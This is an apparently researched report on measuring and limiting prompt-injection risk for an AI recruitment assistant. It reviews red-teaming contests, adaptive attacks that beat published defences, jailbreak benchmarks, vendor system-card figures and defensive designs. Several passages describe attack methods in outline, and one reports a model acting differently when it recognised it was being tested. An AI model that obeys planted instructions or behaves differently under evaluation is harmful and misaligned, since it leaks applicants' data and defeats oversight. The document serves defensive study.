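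Suppose that callers trick the clerk once every five years and attackers trick the assistant once every ten (both figures are invented). The assistant is twice as safe only if the leaks are the same size. A clerk might send out one or two files before growing suspicious, while an assistant with access to every file could send thousands within minutes. Clerks also differ from one another, whereas a wording that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the identical copies that other employers use.

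The comparison also assumes that the assistant replaces the clerk. If the employer keeps the clerk, who can still open and send files, the assistant's leaks add to the clerk's, and the expected total rises from 0.2 to 0.3 leaks a year.

Few employers are likely to know how often callers have deceived their staff, so the baseline may be a guess. Koessler and colleagues point out that if the baseline includes competitors' AI systems, each company can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to everyone else's. They also recommend stating any increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

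### A ceiling on attack success rate

Engineers can test a ceiling on the attack success rate directly. They run a thousand hostile CVs through the assistant, count the successes and repeat the exercise whenever the vendor changes the model. But the harm also depends on how many attacks arrive and how much damage each success does:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × success rate × harm per success

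The following figures are invented.

| System | Attempts per year | Success rate | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that only ranks CVs | 50 | 10% | €1,000 | €5,000 |
| Assistant that can send out files | 50 | 2% | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Public chatbot that attackers make write insults | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | €10 | €10,000 |

Under a rule that attacks may succeed at most 5% of the time, the ranking assistant would fail even though it does the least harm, and the most harmful assistant would pass.

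The number of attempts can also change quickly. More applicants will try hidden instructions if they hear that the method works, and a single attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A success rate is therefore a poor criterion by itself, but it is a useful target once a company has decided how much harm it can accept and estimated how many attacks to expect.

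### A list of forbidden actions

A company can also list actions that the system must never be able to take, such as opening the file of anyone except the applicant under review. Other software has to block the model's access to those files, because an instruction to the model is not enough.

This makes the criterion relatively easy to check, because an engineer can inspect the assistant's permissions without guessing what attackers will write. Amer and colleagues also proved that a monitor can enforce this kind of ban without error.

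A real monitor may have bugs or the wrong settings, though. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what the field most needs. Detailed permission systems for AI agents came third in importance, and ways to prove that a system cannot take specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without authorisation, came ninth. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, but the ranking suggests that companies cannot yet simply buy this kind of proof.

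A list of banned actions cannot cover manipulated rankings, and some dangerous actions are also useful. A ban on all outgoing messages would stop an attacker from sending files by email, but it would also stop the assistant from inviting anyone to an interview. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an assistant that may read internal notes and write to applicants can send the notes to an applicant.

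### What developers of the most capable models do

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that developers of frontier models were setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. A developer might set one at the ability to give useful help with a biological weapon. The developers did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of the harm they would accept.

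The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is meant to make such decisions more disciplined. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It does not apply to systems built on those models, such as the hiring assistant. Signatories commit to specifying risk acceptance criteria and using them when deciding whether to develop or release a model.

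According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk. It must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. It then compares its estimates with risk tiers it defined beforehand. These tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. If any risk is unacceptable, the developer must add protections and repeat the process before release.

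The developer still chooses how much risk is acceptable. CSET thinks defining the tiers in advance will at least stop companies from adjusting their tolerance shortly before a release. Outsiders will have trouble checking this, because companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only in limited circumstances. EU regulators are better placed to check. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or recalling a model.

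Companies' own frameworks show why someone needs to check. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), an assessment for the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received one of seven marks on each criterion, from 0% if it did not mention the criterion to 100% for exemplary practice. The total gave equal weight to how companies identify risks, analyse them, reduce them and organise responsibility for them.

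The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 35% for Anthropic, with a median of 18.5%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. All twelve companies scored zero for stating a tolerance as a quantity of harm multiplied by its probability. The reviewers read only the frameworks, so a company may be more or less careful than its score suggests. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Neither limitation casts much doubt on the zero scores, because anyone can check the frameworks for such a tolerance.

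Stelling and colleagues also found that Anthropic weakened a security standard one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which had to meet it. Anthropic's policy required the standard, called ASL-3, for models above a certain level of danger. The change weakened the required protection against insiders who might steal the model, and the reviewers found no justification for it. The old requirement may have been unrealistic, and it concerned theft of the model rather than prompt attacks. But when a company relaxes a requirement a week before it has to meet it, outsiders have little reason to believe that the requirement constrained the release.

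Other limits have become vaguer. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as the ability to substantially speed up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. Its September 2025 version dropped the figure and the dates. That version also let the company justify a release on the grounds that the model would add little to the risk from competitors' models, the kind of baseline Koessler and colleagues warned about.

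When Stelling and colleagues revised their study in 2026, the median barely changed, at 18%. While they were working on the revision, Anthropic published a third version of its policy, which dropped its commitment to pause development even if competitors did not pause theirs. This time the company explained its reasons at length, which lets outsiders dispute the decision.

### A criterion for the recruitment assistant

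The hypothetical employer combines a ceiling on harm with a short list of forbidden actions. The ceiling is one expected successful theft of applicants' data in ten years, or 0.1 a year. Under the list, the assistant may not open any file except that of the applicant under review or write to anyone except that applicant. The ceiling covers harm that the list fails to prevent, for example because of a mistake in the software that enforces it.

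The employer then has to define a theft, which here means any incident in which a prompt attack gives someone an applicant's data that they have no right to see. The ceiling covers all routes of attack together, such as CVs and emails. If the employer gave each of five routes its own ceiling of 0.1, it would be accepting up to 0.5 thefts a year. Because every estimate will be uncertain, the employer also requires the top of the estimated range, not just the best guess, to be below 0.1.

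If thefts happen independently and at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one is about 10% in any given year and about 63% over ten years. A single year with one theft or none would therefore not prove whether the employer had judged the risk correctly.

The size of a theft matters as much as the frequency. With 100,000 applicants a year, 0.1 thefts a year and one file per theft, each applicant's yearly risk is 0.1 divided by 100,000, or one in a million. If each theft exposed all 100,000 files, that risk would be one in ten. The same criterion would permit both cases, so it relies on the forbidden-actions list to keep thefts small. Applied to each of a vendor's 200 customers, the same ceiling would allow 20 thefts a year in total.

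The figure of 0.1 needs its own justification. Koessler and colleagues write that regulators choose a limit by looking at the risks people already accept in daily life, copying another industry's limit, or weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators have copied another industry. No established limit exists for stolen CVs, so the employer might start with its own record of data leaks and consider how a theft would harm the applicants. It is less clear whether the employer should make that choice alone, since the applicants bear most of the harm.

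The ceiling does not cover manipulated rankings, which need a separate criterion. Comparing the assistant with human recruiters may work better than counting successful attacks, because nobody can say exactly what the right ranking would have been. The employer could first measure how often exaggerated claims win candidates interviews from human recruiters, then require that hidden text move candidates up the assistant's list no more often than that.

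For data theft, the employer can turn its ceiling of 0.1 successful attacks a year into a target for testing. If it expects 50 CVs a year with hostile instructions and cautiously assumes that all are meant to steal data, no more than one in 500 may succeed (0.1 ÷ 50, or 0.2%). If only five a year are meant to steal data, the limit is 2%. If a determined attacker sends 1,000, the limit is 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

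## Measuring how often attacks succeed

The employer's ceiling of 0.1 successful data thefts a year is only useful if someone can estimate how often attacks on the assistant succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. The rate depends heavily on those conditions. In a public contest in late 2025, people made 8,648 successful attacks on AI agents, which was 3.2% of all their attempts but 12.8% of the attempts they chose to submit for judging.

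### Defining the attack

Before testing, engineers need to write down the attacker's goal, access and number of attempts. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, start from ordinary penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system, but point out that an AI system can fail without a break-in. In their example, a security assistant reads planted text and downgrades a serious alert, so no human deals with it. They count a failure as a successful attack only if an attacker had a feasible way to cause it and it kept the system from doing something it was supposed to do. This excludes ordinary mistakes, such as the hiring assistant confusing two applicants with the same name.

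In the data theft test, an attempt succeeds if any information from another applicant's file reaches a message or page that the attacker can read. The attacker can send CVs and emails but cannot log in to the employer's systems. The employer should probably show its testers the assistant's instructions, since a real attacker might guess them or get the assistant to reveal them.

Attacks can succeed far more often when the attacker gets more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures for ten and 100 attempts would be 38% and 99%. The real figures are lower, probably because some kinds of attack almost always fail and others often succeed. To measure the risk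 from a persistent attacker, a company therefore has to let its testers make repeated attempts rather than extrapolate from single ones.

Engineers also need to test the whole system, including its filters, permissions and connections to other software, because a model that is safe in one product can be easy to attack in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding system, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen.

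The employer could run its test on a copy of the assistant filled with invented applicants. Engineers would record how often the model tried to open the wrong file and how often any data got out. The second figure determines whether the assistant meets the ceiling. If the model often tries to open the wrong file but no data gets out, the employer is relying entirely on the software that enforces the permissions and should check it carefully. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also looks at what agents do. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, attackers got agents to send phishing emails, run malware and give away users' login details more easily than they could with leading American models.

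### Attackers who adapt

A defence may pass a test that reuses old attacks only because its developer has already seen them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Researchers typically tested a defence with a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that had little computing time and was not tailored to the defence.

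Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method to suit each defence. Some of their programs wrote an attack, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Two of the defences were simple additions to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to set trusted text apart, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step that the model had to complete before it could carry out the user's request, so repeating the request does nothing to stop it.

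Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power. These figures therefore do not mean that 95% of hostile CVs would succeed. Most applicants send one CV and never find out how the assistant assessed it. But if the vendor sells its assistant to anyone, an attacker could buy access, practise for a week and send the employer only the version that worked.

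### The Gray Swan competition

The strongest public evidence on how well agents withstand attackers who adapt comes from a contest in late 2025. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and CAISI helped to analyse the data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 different attempts against 13 leading models.

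The contest had 41 scenarios. Depending on the scenario, the agent used tools such as email, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. The contestant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a file, and had to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. Software checked most of the actions, and a language model judged most of the answers.

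Contestants successfully attacked all 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

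More capable models were not reliably safer, so an employer cannot assume that paying for one will improve protection. Across the 13 models, attack success rates correlated only weakly with scores on a hard science test, and the correlation could easily have been due to chance.

Dziemian and colleagues report that 4.82% of attacks on agents that used tools succeeded, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because the contestants made so many attempts, but it accounts only for random variation. A few skilled people had a large influence on the results, and contestants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so another group could easily produce a rate outside that range.

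The contest was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers asked developers to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. But an expert could exceed these rates, because the averages include beginners' failures and everyone's early drafts.

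Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models did best. Favouritism probably doesn't explain this, because contestants saw the models only under random code names and the organisers shared the full data with the British and American government institutes. The results also fit those of an earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In that contest, people made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

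Developers have since replaced the models in both contests. Gray Swan now repeats its competition, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents as companies run them. That contest should be more useful to an employer choosing a product.

### A benchmark for jailbreaks

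A jailbreak usually produces text, so someone has to judge whether the text is harmful. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that anyone can download. They gave each model 264 harmful requests, first in plain words and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The published results cover 11 techniques. MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared tests for AI, keeps the exact attacks secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass.

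Across all the models, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% when harmful requests were worded plainly to 18.65% when they were disguised. The starting rate matters because unsafe answers that a model would have given anyway could be mistaken for successful jailbreaks. Requests about violent crime showed the largest change, from 1.56% answered unsafely when worded plainly to 16.67% when disguised. Role-play and ready-made templates worked best, producing unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with less than 15% for codes and unusual characters.

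Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when not attacked. They may have recognised the techniques and refused, or failed to understand the disguised requests. The automated judge may also have failed to understand some of the answers. Maple and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

The judge, a group of language models, made many errors when the team compared it with human labels. It passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. The second error rate cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have reported an overall unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, about twice the figure it gave. The answers with human labels were probably harder to judge than most, so readers cannot use the two error rates to correct the headline results. Maple and colleagues also warn against treating those results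 as precise.

The benchmark does not include adaptive attackers, long conversations or agents that use tools. A company can use it to compare how models respond to known jailbreaks, but a good score would be weak evidence that the hiring assistant protects applicants' files.

### What AI companies report

Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards are unusually detailed. The figures below come from its cards for three models released in 2026, as VentureBeat and The Decoder report them.

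| Model and test | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer | Up to 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer | Up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 using a browser | Each attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 using a browser | Each attempt, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Gray Swan's test | Up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
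| Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 using a browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The two Gray Swan results suggest progress from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from September. It describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model at the time on that outside test. Anthropic has since released another generation, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists prompt injection among the subjects of the new system card.

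According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, an April 2026 model since followed by newer ones, covers only known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services. The card gives a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of an attack success rate.

Outside tests give some idea of how often attacks succeed against Google's models. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model in the competition and ran them again with one attempt each and no added filters. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.5%.

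Nobody can rank the three companies from these numbers. Anthropic's figures alone range from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the model, the task, the number of attempts and the safeguards. OpenAI's score would improve if it trained its model on the known attacks in the test, even if the model remained vulnerable to new ones. Google's figures come from attacks that people developed against older models. Ranking the companies this way would also penalize openness, because a company that publishes a 31.5% failure rate measured without safeguards would look worse than one that publishes only a high score against known attacks.

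A fair comparison would use the same attackers, tasks and number of attempts for every company. Gray Swan's competition comes close, but it compares models with the filters off, whereas the employer is buying a finished product.

### How many clean trials the employer needs

The employer expects about 50 CVs a year that contain instructions aimed at the assistant. It also allows for 50 hostile emails a year (an invented figure), for a total of about 100 attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of stealing data, the employer could expect one theft a year, ten times its ceiling of 0.1. To stay within that ceiling, the employer needs a success rate no higher than 0.1 ÷ 100, or 0.1%.

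Suppose the engineers run 300 attacks and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a system with a small weakness can get through 300 attacks by luck. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that n attacks in a row will fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if no attack succeeds in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. The 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. For 300 trials with no successes, the upper bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, at least one attack would succeed in more than 95% of such 300-trial tests.

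The employer's ceiling applies to the top of its estimated range, so the employer needs an upper bound of 0.1% on the attack success rate, which takes about 3,000 clean trials, meaning trials in which no attack succeeds. A test that allows for one success needs about 4,750 trials, and a test that allows for two needs about 6,300. If the employer expected 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, it would need 30,000 clean trials.

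By the same rule, Claude Opus 5's result of zero in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3%, even if those scenarios were a random sample of the tasks that matter to the employer. The result is good, but 2.3% is 23 times the rate the employer can accept, so the test was too small to show whether the model's failure rate is low enough.

A test of 3,000 trials is also hard to pass. An assistant with a true attack success rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass with no successful attacks only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it would pass 74% of the time. A vendor that wants to pass reliably must either make its product much safer than the limit or pay for a larger test that allows a few successful attacks.

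Thousands of trials need not be expensive. The prizes in the Gray Swan competition came to about 15 cents per attempt, although that excludes the cost of running the models and the contest. Finding skilled attackers who will keep inventing new methods is likely to be harder than paying for the trials.

### How a clean result can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the test attacks are a fair sample of the attacks the assistant will face. Real attackers may be more skilled or think of something the testers did not. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL model on Claude Opus 4.5, almost none worked. Someone who had tested Opus 4.5 with only those attacks would have reported almost no successes, even though contestants had already beaten it in 13 scenarios.

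Suppose the employer's assistant passes 3,000 trials with older attacks. The following year, five of the 100 real attackers use a new method that works 40% of the time (both figures are invented). The employer can then expect two thefts, which is 20 times its ceiling. Another 3,000 trials with the old attacks would not have revealed the problem. The statistical bound was correct for the old attacks, but the employer also needed one for the new method.

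The trials may also be less independent than they look. Engineers can produce 3,000 hostile CVs by writing 100 versions of each of 30 ideas, changing only the names and wording. If all of them fail, the engineers have learned a lot about those 30 ideas but not much about a new one. Treating each idea as a single trial gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of ideas that would work.

Running each idea only once causes the opposite problem, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. Many of the successful attacks in the competition failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of going unnoticed in one run, but less than a 0.1% chance of going unnoticed in ten runs. The employer therefore needs many different ideas and several runs of each.

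An automated judge can also miss successful attacks. If it missed 16.4% of thefts, the rate at which the MLCommons judge marked unsafe answers as safe, the employer would need about 3,600 trials with no detected theft instead of 3,000. Theft is easier to check than harmful text because engineers can put unique made-up details in the test files and search for them in everything the assistant sends. But a simple search could miss details that the assistant had translated or encoded.

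The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. The audit covered the model's general conduct, not prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. Still, an employer whose test files all belong to "Test Applicant 1" and "Test Applicant 2" is taking an unnecessary risk, since realistic invented applicants would make the test harder to recognise.

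Running the same attacks with the safeguards off helps show whether a low success rate is due to the safeguards or to weak attacks. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them, so the safeguards stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This result does not show how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who had studied them.

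Repeating a test until it comes out clean is another way to get a false result. An assistant with a true attack success rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a successful attack. If the vendor runs the whole test 20 times without improving the product, it has about a 64% chance of getting at least one clean run. The vendor should therefore report every run, including those before a fix, and say what changed between them.

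A result also applies only to the version tested. If the vendor replaces the language model or gives the assistant access to recruiters' calendars, the 3,000 clean trials no longer measure the risk of the product in use. The employer could ask the vendor for advance notice of such changes and repeat the test before switching them on. Between tests, it could keep files on invented applicants in the live system and set an alarm for any message that contains their details. A single alarm would be stronger evidence about real attackers than another thousand failed attacks from the old list.

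## Choosing controls and deciding when to stop

An employer whose assistant fails its test can add controls, but each one costs money or makes the assistant less useful. Controls differ in how much they rely on a language model's judgement. Training relies on it completely, because the model has to resist the attack. At the other extreme, ordinary software limits what the assistant can do, so even an attacker who fully fools the model may gain little.

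Companies have little data for estimating what defences cost. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the largest group of papers on defences discusses cost only in general terms. The papers that report figures tested different systems on different tasks, so a buyer cannot use those figures to rank the defences.

### Training and filters

A developer can train a model on examples of attacks to keep it on the user's task. *SecPO* (2026) describes one such method. Across three kinds of adaptive attack, the highest success rate against the trained model was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model with similar training. This training doesn't interrupt anyone, but most employers depend on the model's developer to do it. Even with the training, a skilled attacker could succeed far more often than the 0.1% of attempts the employer can accept.

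A filter is usually a second model that looks for attacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two filters in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. One scans the files and web pages Claude reads and adds a warning to any text that looks like an attempt to take control. The other checks risky actions before Claude carries them out. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the material Claude has read, so instructions in a hostile web page cannot reach it directly.

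A stricter filter catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. The action filter has a quick first stage that blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one blocks, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The dangerous actions were cases where Claude had overstepped a user's instructions, not prompt attacks. There were only 52 of them, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. If a CV filter had the same false alarm rates, the employer's recruiters would have to check about 400 honest applications a year with both stages, or 8,500 with only the first.

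Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt attacks from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's programming tool succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the filters and none succeeded with them, so the test provides little evidence of how much the filters add. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, so the results also provide little evidence of how well the filters would stop an attacker who studies them.

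OpenAI has limited faith in filters that classify incoming text as hostile or harmless. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which makes them as hard to detect as lies. Filters often lack the context to detect them.

### Human confirmation

The employer can require the assistant to get a person's approval before it acts, but this works only if the person considers each request. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests. Most of those were probably harmless, so the company also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was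 about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing confirmation with the filter. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But even if developers rejected dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would still approve most of them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

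People seem to pay more attention to requests that are rarer and easier to understand. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Users may reject some of those plans out of taste rather than caution. Still, a recruiter who sees one request a week to send an applicant's file to an unfamiliar address is more likely to notice a problem than one who approves hundreds of routine messages a day.

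### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to consider what an agent can reach, how much harm it could still do with the controls in place, and the worst thing it could complete before someone else has to decide. For example, an agent might read customers' records and draft replies for an employee to approve. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the records and might be able to disclose them another way.

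Good limits can also reduce interruptions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox, which confines an agent within set boundaries, cut approval requests by 84% in the company's internal use. However, Anthropic has found that sandboxes take a lot of work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

A general-purpose agent needs different access for each request, so some systems have the model write its own permissions. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested one of these systems, Progent, with 15 openly available models, most of them small. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Progent cut the attack success rate from 16.7% to 4.9%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 59.4% to 43.8%. The models had written some permissions too loosely and others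 too tightly. Larger models did not fix this, and in one family the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest.

The hiring assistant is easier to restrict because it does the same job 100,000 times a year. An engineer can write its permissions once, based on the employer's list of forbidden actions.

### Designs that separate untrusted text from actions

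An attacker may still be able to misuse the powers an assistant needs for its job. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) identifies three properties that are dangerous together: processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent should have no more than two of them in a session, and one that needs all three should not run without supervision.

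The hiring assistant has all three. The employer could have a person approve every message, or split the assistant so that the part that reads CVs cannot send anything. Meta warns that its rule does not prevent outcomes it considers less serious, such as false information in an agent's answer. A manipulated ranking would fall into that group, although an applicant who lost an interview because of it might consider it serious.

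OpenAI also tries to limit the damage from attacks that get through. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. The employer knows that some customers will deceive the worker, so it caps the refunds. Similarly, ChatGPT checks for attempts to send information from a conversation to a third party. It either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

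*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In one example, an assistant screens CVs. A separate copy of the model, with no tools, reads each CV and returns only fixed items, such as years of experience or a score. Ordinary software then ranks the candidates. An applicant can still trick the model into giving their own CV a high score but cannot make it mark down everyone who worked for a particular company.

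The recruiter loses some flexibility, because the software can compare candidates only on the fixed items. Written summaries of the best candidates require a more complicated design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an applicant could also move up the ranking by sending a particularly good-looking CV. That is true, but when an applicant moves up through a prompt attack, whoever drops below the cut-off as a result still loses an interview.

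CaMeL, a design from 2025, can handle more varied tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains how it works. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and supplies any information the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and checks a security policy before every action. If a CV supplies a new address for confidential files, the software can trace the address to the CV and block its use.

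*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses such designs mathematically. An attacker cannot add an action to the plan but can make the second model give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. In one example without tracking, the second model copies private notes into a reply that the plan would have sent anyway. The employer should therefore not give other applicants' files to the model that reads a CV.

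In the tests by Xu and colleagues, only 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, or 0.14%. But when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%. The number of tokens per task more than tripled, and the models often wrote programs that would not run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that engineers also have to document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the first model writes its program before seeing any output. This is a modest job that they need to do only once for each set of tools.

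Xu and colleagues' own design, CapLite, chooses its actions before reading anything untrusted. It then blocks any action whose recipient, amount or destination the user did not state or confirm. No attack succeeded against it in the same test, and it used fewer tokens than an unprotected agent, but it completed only 28.1% of tasks. It also doesn't restrict the wording of messages.

Agents fail so many tasks under these designs because they often have to decide what to do next based on what they read, and attackers exploit that. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that most could not support tasks that require such decisions. The hiring assistant would probably fail fewer tasks, since it follows the same steps for every applicant.

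### Limits on accumulated risk

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, quantitative risk-based access control, in which the system keeps a running total of measurable risks during a task and intervenes when the total gets too high. This can catch an attack made up of individually permitted actions, such as restarting a service repeatedly until nobody can use it.

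A language model first turns the user's request into limits, such as a named recipient or a maximum payment. RATION adds a list of tools that similar past tasks have used, and thresholds for the number of actions and tokens. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of past harmless tasks, so about one harmless task in 20 will exceed it. Ordinary software blocks any action that breaks a limit or uses an unlisted tool. If the agent crosses a threshold, the software makes it reconsider and then raises the threshold by 50%.

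Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and GPT-5.4 for DTap. In the table, the detector looks for prompt attacks in incoming text. Tool Filter has the model choose its tools before it reads anything untrusted, then disables the rest. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of tasks completed without an attack.

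| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% / 86.0% | 53.7% / 68.3% | 38.7% / 80.7% |
| Detector | 9.0% / 50.5% | 1.0% / 1.7% | 26.3% / 56.3% |
| Tool Filter | 3.4% / 34.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.2% / 29.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% / 42.5% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 28.4% / 68.7% |
| RATION | 0.0% / 83.6% | 1.4% / 63.3% | 16.5% / 80.4% |

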